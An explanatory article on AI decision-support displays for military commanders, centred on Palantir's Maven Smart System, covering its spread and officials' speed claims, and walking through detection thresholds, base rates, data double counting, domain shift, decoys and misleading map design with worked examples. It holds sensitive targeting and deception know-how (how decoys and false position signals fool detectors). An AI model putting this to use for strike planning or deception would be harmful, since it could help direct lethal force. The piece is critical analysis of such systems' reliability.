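# AI-assisted battlefield displays for military commanders and how they can mislead

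## What does a commander's display show, and which parts does AI now produce?

A military headquarters works from a common operational picture, a shared map display of friendly, enemy and other forces. It usually fills a large screen at the front of the operations room, and staff officers keep copies open at their desks with the layers their jobs require. This lets people who have to act together, often from far apart, work from the same account of where everyone is. For most of the twentieth century, staff made that account by hand. Software now produces a growing share of it, and some of that software uses machine-learning models to find objects in images, rank possible targets and write text.

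A program of this kind is called an AI decision-support system. It analyses data and offers findings, rankings or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. Because a commander using one decides from a picture that the software helped to make, errors in that picture can lead to a wrong decision.

### What is on the screen

The lowest layer is a map or satellite image, with symbols on top. NATO members have agreed on the symbols' shapes and colours so that an officer from one army can read another's map. A blue rectangle stands for a friendly unit, a red diamond for a hostile one, a green square for a neutral party, and a yellow frame shaped like a four-leaf clover for anything not yet identified. Signs inside the frame show the kind of unit (a diagonal cross for infantry, an oval for tanks), and marks above it show the unit's size. A dashed outline means that the identity is assumed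 or that the position is only planned.

Most moving symbols represent tracks. A track is a system's running record of the position, movement and identity of one supposed object. Tracks do not always match real objects one to one, because two radars that detect the same aircraft can produce two tracks, and two lorries driving close together can be recorded as one. Data fusion, which combines reports from several sources into one estimate of what is where, is meant to prevent both mistakes.

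Staff also draw overlays showing boundaries between units, supply routes, minefields, the reach of an air-defence battery, and areas where nobody may fire. The display usually has lists and panels beside the map. A target list gives each target's location, type and priority, and whether someone has approved it. Status panels cover things like ammunition, fuel, weather and the number of aircraft ready to fly.

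All of this reaches the screen through an interpretation layer, which is all the steps that classify, merge, rank, draw and summarise the stored data before the commander sees it. A symbol looks equally reliable whether it is based on drone video from a minute ago or a database entry from ten years ago. To tell the difference, the commander needs the item's provenance, the record of where it came from, when it was observed and what has happened to it since. Without provenance, it is hard to spot a stale record, an entry that is no longer true but still appears as current.

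A commander's display is meant to support situation awareness, which is knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A map with accurate symbols shows what is present but may leave the commander to work out the rest.

Readers of a display can trust the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. An analyst who accepts the label "missile launcher" on a fuel truck has made the first kind of mistake, and one who never looks at the unlabelled part of the image risks the second. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's correct advice in favour of one's own or another person's judgment. To avoid both errors, a reader would have to know how often the machine is right. Many displays seem to provide this through a confidence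 score, which is the number a model attaches to its own output. The score is a probability only if testing has shown that it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the items marked 90% are right.

### From counters on a table to boxes on a video

In 1940, plotters in Royal Air Force operations rooms pushed counters across a table map as reports came in by telephone. The wall clock had coloured five-minute segments, and each counter matched the colour of the segment in which its report arrived, so an officer in the gallery could see how old each report was. Armies did much the same for decades with paper maps, clear plastic sheets and grease pencils.

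The first task computers took over was drawing the display. From the late 1950s, the American air-defence network SAGE used computers to turn radar returns into tracks on screens, while operators identified the aircraft. By the invasion of Iraq in 2003, many US vehicles carried transmitters that reported their position by satellite, so the blue symbols for friendly forces moved automatically. The red symbols for enemy forces still depended largely on people reporting what they had seen.

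Since about 2017, software has begun to propose what the red symbols represent, which of them matter most and what to do about them.

| Element on the display | How staff used to produce it | What software does now |
|---|---|---|
| Detections on imagery | Analysts watched video and marked what they saw | Computer-vision models draw boxes and attach labels, which an analyst can review |
| Merged tracks | Plotters and radar operators judged which reports concerned one object | Fusion software matches the reports and keeps one record |
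| Ranked targets and weapons | Officers compared lists, ranges and stocks | An algorithm puts the candidates in order |
| Suggested courses of action | Planners wrote out the options | A planning tool or a language model drafts them |
| Plain-language answers | An officer searched several databases or rang someone who could | A language model draws on the data and writes a reply |

The technologies in the right-hand column have little in common. Track fusion mostly uses statistical methods that predate the current wave of AI. A computer-vision model learns from labelled pictures to do one narrow job, while a large language model learns from enormous quantities of text and will produce an answer to almost any question. The last row covers language-model summaries, which are texts a large language model writes from reports or data, either in answer to a question or on a schedule. A fault in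 one row can pass into the next, since a summary may describe tracks that were built from detections.

### Maven Smart System

The main example in 2026 is Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon and, in a separate version, for NATO. It descends from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It distinguishes "Maven" from Maven Smart System, which press reports tend to conflate. Maven is the wider programme, which includes the models that recognise targets in imagery. Maven Smart System is the software platform that displays the map, and those models are one of its many feeds.

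At US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a figure CSIS takes from journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The data includes drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) also lists troop records, logistics and the status of supply chains.

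Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite or live drone imagery with a yellow box on the user's screen, and a person can check the label in the interface. CSIS describes the next steps from the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which show the process when every step works. The user selects a detected target and compares the weapons available nearby by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank the options. The user then picks one, orders the strike from the same interface and watches the effects through the same sensor feeds.

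The language model sits on top of these systems, in a layer Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool there, Maven Threads, lets users analyse uploaded documents. Another, Maven Agent Studio, provides assistants that can access an organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build small language-model functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (the US agency for satellite imagery and maps), told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. He said they can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models.

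Sources disagree about how much depends on this layer. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that Claude, the model from the AI company Anthropic that Maven used first, was an add-on. The parts that fuse data and assess bomb damage are older than any large language model, and on this account Claude did not recommend targets but helped the operator use the other modules. An anonymous official whom Manson interviewed made a much larger claim, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The two accounts are compatible, since a better interface to existing modules might save a lot of time. But "interface" understates the layer's role, because a model that turns thousands of yellow boxes into a statement about a pattern adds an interpretation, and the person who reads the statement may never look at the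 boxes.

That person may not have Maven open. Officials frequently used the technology when compiling one-page briefs for their superiors, according to a BBC report reprinted in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The BBC's only source for this had seen a demonstration by Palantir.

The language model that writes the text changed during 2026, but accounts differ on when. In February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In May CBS News (2026) reported that Claude still powered Maven's plain-English queries at a US-led exercise in Morocco. By September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was telling reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models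 "months ago". He also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). But several people told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the Pentagon was still using it in the last days of September. On 5 October the Pentagon said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

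The Pentagon says the US version now uses ChatGPT and Grok. The change of models makes it harder to judge how reliable an on-screen summary is, because an error rate measured on one model does not carry over to its replacement.

### How far it has spread

In May 2024, Maven was due to reach thousands of users at five US combatant commands, the joint headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a function such as space (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Less than two years later, every combatant command had it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that Maven would become a programme of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. He also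 moved its oversight to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which had previously shared the work with the geospatial agency.

CSIS estimated that the Maven Smart System had roughly 80,000 users, based on a report of 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months. On 22 September 2026, a Pentagon official said there were more than 100,000, according to the headline of Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. These totals may well include people who seldom log in. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, cites Rear Admiral Liam Hulin as saying that Central Command had 13,000 accounts and 2,500 people who used the system at least a few times a week. If that ratio held across all 100,000 users, about 20,000 would be regular users.

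The US Marine Corps opened Maven to authorised personnel across the service, including reserves, on 1 October 2026. Its earlier licence covered only certain commands, on one secret-level network. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that some 5,500 Marines had used Maven in the month before an August training summit, and that the Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand. Units are therefore starting to enter information on the same platform that displays it to commanders.

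NATO bought its version in 2025 for the headquarters of its supreme commander in Europe. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) dates that milestone to 22 June 2026 and reports that a NATO board separately cleared the system for the alliance's classified network. The trade press called the milestone "full operational capability", omitting "technical". Under either name, it means that the system met the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. The announcement includes no evidence on whether commanders make better decisions with the system. The NATO version works with models from France's Mistral AI and from Meta, and more are planned.

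Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports a claim by Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, that the alliance built and deployed more than 50 applications in the system during 2025, all with NATO's data on NATO's servers. Officials told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that a country that gives NATO intelligence can restrict how others use it, and that NATO staff write those restrictions into the system. Two officers looking at the "common" picture may therefore see different things.

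Member states have made their own choices about adopting Maven. Germany and France had not adopted it for their own forces by October 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. Part of the worry is dependence on an American company. Palantir says that neither it nor the US government can remotely switch off a customer's system. On 30 November 2026, Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland had signed a contract for Maven. Udinmwen (2026), in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, puts the contract's value at $300 million.

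Ukraine's own system, Delta, grew out of volunteers' work and now belongs to the defence ministry. It gathers reports from drones, satellites, sensors and observers on one map that troops can open on a laptop, tablet or phone. Units use it to share enemy positions and plan operations, and its developers have added streamed drone video and software that detects vehicles in the footage. The map is available to much lower ranks than a headquarters screen is, and many of its users also add reports to it.

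### Why militaries want it

The first reason is volume. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unseen. CSIS quotes an estimate from Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. US officials say that Maven also processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading them would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days. This makes it hard to argue that a headquarters should do without software, but also hard to see how anyone could check the software's work by reading the same pages.

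Users also want fewer separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that going from a detected target to a strike had taken eight or nine systems, and people had to move detections between them. By September, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, he was saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems and that his department was adding logistics, readiness and budget data. The U.S. Army likewise says, in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, that Maven automates tasks soldiers did on an older map system, the Command Post Computing Environment. Colonel David argues for the NATO version by saying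 that AI pointed at only one system does not get the whole picture.

This is probably the soundest part of the case. Copying grid references by hand between eight screens is slow and causes mistakes. A single platform removes those mistakes, but it also removes the chance that someone comparing two screens will notice a discrepancy.

Officials talk most about speed. At the exercise in Morocco, Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that his staff had made a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target and ordered the artillery to fire. Stanley says that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite imagery now get it in minutes, with the detections already marked. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, describes hours or days of work being done in seconds. In the war with Iran, which began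 on 28 February 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before. Officials say more than 2,000 targets were struck in the first 96 hours.

According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq during exercises in 2023 and 2024.

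These claims come from people who use, run or sell the system, so they deserve some skepticism. Leonguerrero's two or three hours is an estimate from memory, and nobody ran the same drill with the same staff and the old tools. The 18th Airborne comparison is between an exercise and a war. More importantly, minutes saved and targets struck measure output, and none of these figures comes with a count of how many detections, rankings or summaries were wrong. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cites no error rates. After an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, Defense One came to nearly the opposite view, that targets now move through the process faster than people can validate them.

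## How does a sensor reading become a symbol on the map?

Suppose a drone photographs a road, and one of the vehicles on it is a missile launcher. Before a red diamond appears on the commander's screen, software must make a series of decisions about one small patch of that photograph. Each step passes its answer to the next but tends to omit how uncertain that answer is. *Efficient representation of 3D spatial data for defense-related applications* (Kahl, Hebel and Arens, 2025) divides the path from sensor to map into collection, fusion, aggregation and usage, but following a single vehicle requires finer steps.

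| Step | Decision | What often drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is there an object in this patch of the image? | Every patch the model passed over |
| Classification | Which label fits best? | The labels that came second and third |
| Threshold | Is the score high enough to show? | Everything below the line, and often the score itself |
| Track matching | Is this a new object or one already on the map? | The other possible pairings |
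| Fusion | What do all the reports together imply? | Which source contributed what, and where sources disagreed |
| Database link | Which known unit or site does it belong to? | Doubt about the match, and the age of the entry |
| Drawing | Which symbol goes where? | The time of observation and the possible error in position |
| Ranking | Which items come first? | How narrowly one item beat the next |

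Systems differ in the order of these steps and in how much of the underlying data they keep. Some let a user click on a symbol to see the original image, but that link may be lost when someone copies the symbol into a slide or sends it to another headquarters.

### Finding the object and naming it

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of work on radar images, treats detection and classification as separate stages. Detection locates the parts of a large image that may contain a target, and classification decides what kind of target it is. A launcher won't appear on the map if detection misses it, and may appear as a fuel truck if classification gets it wrong.

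A failed detection is harder to notice, because an empty patch of map looks the same whether the model searched it and found nothing or no sensor ever covered it. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that object detectors produce no probability that an area is unoccupied, so users have no estimate to check or correct. Kahl and colleagues describe a similar loss with laser scanners. The usual data format stores the points where pulses hit a surface but does not distinguish space the pulses crossed from space they never reached. An officer who plans a route through a blank area is therefore assuming it is empty, although the software has not estimated whether it is.

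A typical neural network computes one raw number per label for each object it finds. The numbers might be 4 for "launcher", 2 for "fuel truck" and 1 for "bus". A function called softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to each of these powers and divides each result by the total, which gives roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. The display shows "launcher, 84%" and omits the other two labels.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that these scores obey the basic rules of probability, since each lies between zero and one and they add up to one, but that nothing in the procedure makes them calibrated. If training had left the network with raw numbers twice as large, the same photograph would score 98% for "launcher", and the labels would stay in the same order. In the paper's example, the network's scores were too close to zero and one, and a correction moved them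 towards the middle.

Softmax also divides the full 100% among the labels the network has. Unless its developers have added a "none of these" option, a network whose only labels are launcher, fuel truck and bus must classify a combine harvester as one of the three.

### The threshold, and why most of the symbols can be wrong

A detector produces many low-scoring candidates, so someone sets a threshold and the display shows only candidates that score above it. Lowering the threshold catches more real launchers but also lets in more false detections.

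In an invented case, an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers. At the chosen threshold, the detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,950 vehicles. It therefore flags 45 launchers and 199 other vehicles. The commander sees 244 identical symbols, of which only 45 (18%) mark actual launchers, and the remaining five launchers have no symbol.

Even without a malfunction, false flags far outnumber correct ones, because there are 199 ordinary vehicles for every launcher and the software mislabels a small share of them. The false flags also inflate totals. CSIS notes that software can largely take over the counting of vehicles in an image, and a count based on these flags would show 244 launchers where there are 50.

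With a stricter threshold, the system might find only 70% of the launchers but wrongly flag just 0.2% of other objects. The map would then show 35 real launchers and about 20 false ones, so 64% of the symbols would be right, and 15 launchers would be missing. Which setting is better depends on whether missing a launcher is worse than firing a missile at a bus. A commander should make that judgment, but an engineer may already have made it by choosing a threshold based on a test set.

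Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same 18%. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the detector is to flag a launcher as another vehicle, here 90% divided by 2%, or 45. Before the report, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives 45 to 199, so the probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher is 45 out of 244, or about 18%.

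The share of symbols that are right depends on where the detector is used, because the starting odds vary from place to place even when the likelihood ratio stays the same. Suppose the same detector, with the same error rates, is used at the gate of a missile base where one vehicle in ten is a launcher. The starting odds are 1 to 9 and the odds after a flag are 45 to 9, so 83% of the symbols are right. A score that tests have shown to be calibrated at the base can therefore be badly wrong on the open road, even if the pictures look much the same.

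### Matching the detection to a track

The software next decides whether the flagged vehicle is new or already on the map. It uses each existing track's last position, speed and heading to predict where that object should be now, and allows a margin around the prediction. An object that was heading east at 40 km/h four minutes ago should be about 2.7 km further east. If the new detection falls within the margin and no other track fits better, the software attaches it to that track. If no track fits, the software starts a new one.

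Matching new sightings to existing tracks works well on an empty road but less well in traffic. When a launcher and a lorry pass each other at a junction, the software can swap them, and the track labelled "launcher" then follows the lorry. The track looks unbroken on the screen, and each good sighting of the lorry makes the mistaken track look better supported. Some tracking methods keep several possible pairings open until later reports resolve the ambiguity, but a map that displays only the leading pairing doesn't show that there were others.

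Sensors' clocks also need to agree. Kahl and colleagues warn that even small mismatches between timestamps can cause large errors in lining up data, especially from fast-moving platforms. A launcher moving at 60 km/h covers 500 metres in 30 seconds, so a sensor whose clock is 30 seconds out can make it appear as two launchers on the map.

### Fusion and double counting

Several reports may now belong to one track. Fusion software can combine them using Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by each report's likelihood ratio in turn, as long as the reports are independent. Independent here means that a mistake in one report doesn't make a mistake in another more likely.

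Suppose a radar satellite is as good as the drone's detector and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If it also flags the vehicle, the odds that the vehicle is a launcher become 45 × 45 to 199, or 2,025 to 199, which is a probability of 91%. Counting gives the same result. The drone's detector flagged 244 vehicles, and the satellite would also flag about 40 of the 45 launchers among them and four of the 199 others.

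Now suppose both reports come from the same drone image. The detector flags the vehicle, and an analyst who accepts the flag writes a text report, which enters the system as a separate item. If the software treats the two as independent, it multiplies the odds by 45 twice and again gets 91%. But the analyst would have written the report after the flag whether or not the vehicle was a launcher, so the report's likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should have stayed at 18%. If this happens to every flag, all 244 symbols show 91%, and 199 of them are still wrong. A third copy would raise the figure to 99.8%.

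The satellite check produced the 91% figure because it ruled out nearly all the false symbols, while the copied report ruled out none. A commander who is told only that two sources agree cannot tell whether the second source ruled out false symbols or just repeated the first.

Many pairs of reports fall somewhere in between. If the second sensor finds 90% of the launchers but repeats half of the first one's false alarms, its likelihood ratio is 1.8 and the probability rises only to 29%. Two companies' models that examine the same photograph probably fall in this range, because its shadows, blur and camera angle affect both. Maven can take in such detections. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which the system imported an outside AI model's output.

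Engineers call this double counting, or "data incest". *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) gives the formula for multiplying beliefs as if they were independent and labels it "WRONG!"

Circular reporting is the same mistake spread over several organisations. A brigade marks a launcher on its map from a single photograph, and an allied headquarters copies the entry into its own database. An intelligence summary then cites the ally. Everyone has passed on the information in good faith, but the brigade counts the summary as confirmation when it rests on the same photograph.

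*State Estimation* (2026) describes two systems that repeatedly exchange a single estimate. The computed uncertainty shrinks towards zero, even though the real uncertainty stays the same because there was only one observation. The book compares this to the way a rumour becomes "true". If both systems start with the same position and a typical error of 100 metres, each exchange cuts the stated error by about 30%, and after ten exchanges it is roughly 3 metres.

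One remedy is to remove the shared information before combining two estimates. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) notes that this requires tracking the pedigree, or provenance, of every piece of information that a system sends or receives. A system that discards the source of its information at an early step therefore cannot remove the shared information correctly later.

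When it is unclear how much data two position estimates share, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends conservative methods such as covariance intersection. This method combines the estimates without overstating the certainty of the result, whatever the overlap, but it loses a little precision. Applying the same caution to labels would mean counting two reports of unknown origin as one. A headquarters that wants more confirmed targets may not welcome that rule, because some of the reports merged this way will have been independent.

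### Database entry, symbol and rank

The launcher now has a track and a probability. The software or an analyst may then link it to an existing record, for example the record of a missile battalion that intelligence staff believe operates nearby. The link adds useful detail, such as the weapon's likely range and the unit's usual number of launchers, but it also brings in any errors in the record. If staff placed the battalion there because of earlier detections from the same drone, the match is another case of double counting.

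For fixed sites, the database can matter more than a fresh image. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the main US target databases, MIDB and MARS. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on Los Angeles Times reporting about the school strike in Iran, describes this infrastructure as ageing and reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. A perfect detector would not have helped, because a camera can find a building without showing who uses it now.

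The display then reduces the record to a symbol at a point. That point may be the centre of an area several hundred metres across, but the symbol need not show the area's size or the observation's age. Some products keep such details. In 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help find possible targets for Ukraine and passed them on as "points of interest". According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book on Project Maven, the packages it sent often included a time stamp, the elevation and a location that was "slightly imprecise", deliberately or otherwise. With the time stamp, the recipient could at least judge whether a vehicle was likely to have moved.

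The last step ranks the candidates. A ranked list doesn't show how close the scores are, and first and second place may differ by less than the error in either score. Ranking by military value creates another problem, because the most valuable targets are often the rarest. In the invented case, a rule that puts launchers above all other vehicles fills the top 244 places with vehicles flagged as launchers, of which 199 are ordinary traffic. The share of mistakes at the top of such a list can be far higher than a reader would expect from the detector's error rate.

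### What happens when conditions change

The detector's error rates depend on how closely the scene resembles the training data, although the calculations so far used fixed rates. The best-known military example of this comes from the US Air Force.

Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. At first the program had to find one surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor that viewed it from the side and above. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its stated confidence was 90%. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the choice of training data. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* first reported the test,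 and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included the story in its 13 December news digest.

This is one general's spoken account of one test, and it is unclear whether the 25% is the share of missiles the program found or the share of its labels that were correct. The account is also nearly five years old, and it has little value as a measure of current systems. However, newer research keeps finding the mechanism it illustrates.

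The figure for Maven is also dated. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a February 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that when special operators in Somalia tried the first Maven models, from late 2017, more than half of the detections were wrong. During one raid, however, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. Even with most of its detections wrong, the software could be useful if someone checked each one.

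The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer accuracy figure for Maven. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's vision models, has developed criteria for judging the accuracy and reliability of such models. But in *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, from the national-security news site The Cipher Brief, the agency's director offers speed as his best measure of a good year. He says the delay in running imagery through the models had improved by 80% in a year. Even with a newer accuracy figure, a commander could not work out from that number alone what share of the symbols to believe, since the launcher detector finds 90% of its targets and yet 82% of its symbols are wrong.

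In more recent open research, the Dutch research institute TNO tested models on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle, partly covered with artificial snow, rain or solid bars. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) reports that scattered specks reduced accuracy more than solid blocks covering the same area. One model identified 81% of the vehicles in clear pictures. Its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when bars covered about 80% of the image, and by 60 points when simulated rain covered the same share.

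The team also retrained the last layer of one model on military vehicles, which raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88%. Across every level of simulated snow, however, the published scores average about 30% accuracy before retraining and 32% after. A buyer who saw only the clear-weather result would have expected a much better system. The snow consisted of grey dots painted on ordinary photographs, and the team ran each test once, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real snow.

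Camouflage causes a similar problem. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, also led from TNO, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) found that detectors trained on uncovered vehicles did much worse on vehicles under branches, netting or multi-spectral covers, which also make vehicles harder to detect outside visible light. The vehicles were still easy to see in the close-up photographs, but similar types were hard to tell apart because the covering hid their distinguishing details. On a display, this error would put the wrong label on a correctly placed box.

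To address this, they used an image generator to add camouflage to the training pictures. This raised a standard detection score, which runs from 0 to 100, by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. The score rose by only 4.4 points for multi-spectral covers, even after the team had tuned the generator on real examples. Developers can therefore prepare a detector for disguises they know and can imitate, which leaves an opponent a reason to try new ones. In 2026, Air Force Times quoted a Ukrainian weapon maker as saying that autonomous targeting works in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

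Terrain can have the same effect even when no one is trying to hide. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that learns to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston. It might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different from above. They add that operators can't always see the drop in performance.

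A model's confidence often does not fall when its accuracy does, so the user may get no warning of errors. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar settings, reports that calibration often breaks when conditions change. Scores can become too high or too low, by different amounts for different classes, sizes and regions, so they may still be reliable for lorries but not for launchers. For radar, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that detectors tend towards overconfidence when the echoes differ from those in training. The detector's outputs and unlabelled data, the paper also notes, are generally not enough to establish how well it is performing in the new setting, so somebody has to find out what was really there.

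A threshold can fail in the same way. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies that set thresholds once, on images like the training images, and then applied them in new conditions. In one study, the detector's main fault was missing objects. In the other, which used foggy street scenes, correcting the confidence scores made them better reflect how often the detector was right, but fog still degraded its ability to place objects. The review concludes that neither approach guarantees a miss rate in the new conditions. A military test report's figure of "90% of launchers found" may therefore not hold in fog.

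### Decoys and false positions

Unlike bad weather, an opponent can mislead the system deliberately, for example by building a convincing dummy launcher. The sensor photographs a real object, and the software accurately detects something shaped like a launcher. There is no error for the software to catch at this stage, so the dummy gets a label, a track and a symbol like any other detected object.

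If the invented case also includes 50 convincing dummy launchers, the detector flags 45 of them, and the share of correct symbols falls from 18% to 16%. The drop looks small because most of the symbols were already false. But even a detector that found every real launcher and never mistook ordinary traffic for one would flag all 50 dummies along with the 50 launchers, so half its symbols would be wrong. Improving the image model cannot remove this error if nothing in the image distinguishes the dummies from the real launchers.

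False position signals can also put errors on the map. Many ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System to help avoid collisions. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists these broadcasts among the inputs to MetaConstellation, another Palantir platform, along with satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. A crew can broadcast a false identity or position, or interference with satellite navigation can make an honest transmitter report the wrong place. In both cases, the message arrives in the correct format with a recent time stamp. According to the paper, Palantir says that users of the platform can set rules that trigger automatic notifications, so a false signal that appears to cross a line on the map could set off an alert even if no ship is there.

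The best protection against deception is a second sensor that the same trick does not fool. A thermal camera may show that a supposed launcher has no warm engine, or a radar may show empty sea at a ship's reported position. Fusing the two sensors' reports can expose the deception, but it can also hide it. If the software averages two positions that are 4 km apart, it draws a ship 2 km from both, where neither sensor has reported anything. If it keeps the likelier report and discards the other, the map no longer shows that the sensors disagreed, and the commander loses the only clue to the deception.

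## How can a display mislead when the data behind it are correct?

A commander can draw the wrong conclusion from a map even when every record behind it is accurate. Somebody has to decide which records to draw, how large, in what colour and in how much detail, and those decisions can lead commanders to different conclusions from the same data. Paper maps had this problem too, but it is harder to notice on a screen because the software may make these decisions again each time a user zooms in, applies a filter or asks a new question.

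### Symbols that look surer and newer than they are

A red diamond is either on the map or not, so it doesn't show how strong the evidence for it is. In the invented launcher case, a vehicle with an 18% chance of being a launcher would get the same diamond as one with a 91% chance. NATO's dashed outline helps only a little, because it looks the same for a fair guess and a near-certainty.

Outdated positions are just as hard to see. Say a drone spots a launcher at a crossroads at 10:00, and the launcher can average at most 30 km/h. By 10:10 it could be anywhere within 5 km, an area of about 79 square kilometres. By 10:40 the radius is 20 km and the area is about 1,260 square kilometres, sixteen times as large, but the diamond is still at the crossroads. The database entry correctly records where the launcher was at 10:00, but a commander may mistake this for where it is now. Some software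 instead moves the symbol along the launcher's last known heading. This may be a better guess, but it can make it look as if a sensor is still following the vehicle.

### Blank areas and coloured-in ones

Suppose a headquarters divides its area into 100 squares, and its drones search 40 of them and find supply lorries in eight. The map marks those eight squares and leaves the other 92 blank, but the drones have searched only 32 of the blank ones. If lorries are as common in the 60 unsearched squares as in the 40 searched ones, about 12 of the 60 also contain lorries. An officer who treats every blank square as empty will then be wrong about roughly one in eight of them, even if the drones missed nothing where they searched.

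Shading the unsearched squares would prevent this, but the system has to record where its sensors looked. Kahl and colleagues recommend storing this record in voxel grids, which divide a space into small cubes.

Heat maps can mislead by filling gaps in the data with colour. Suppose observers in one town count ten enemy drones a day, and observers in another town 20 km away count two. Nobody is counting in a village between them, 8 km from the first town. If the software interpolates along a straight line, it gives the village 6.8 drones a day. If it copies the nearest measurement, a method Kahl and colleagues describe for readings such as temperature, it gives the village ten. Both estimates come from the same correct counts, but the map colours the village as solidly as the towns, even though nobody counted drones there.

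Interpolation is often reasonable for temperature, which tends to change gradually from place to place. It is less reliable for drone flights, which depend on where the targets are, so the real number over a village between measured points could be zero or 30. A heat map made from people's reports may also be brightest where there are the most people to send them.

### Cut-offs, groups and ranks

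Four districts had 2, 9, 11 and 19 attacks last week. With a cut-off at ten, the map shows two green districts and two red ones. The districts with 9 and 11 attacks look different, while those with 11 and 19 look the same. If someone moves the cut-off to 12, only one district is red.

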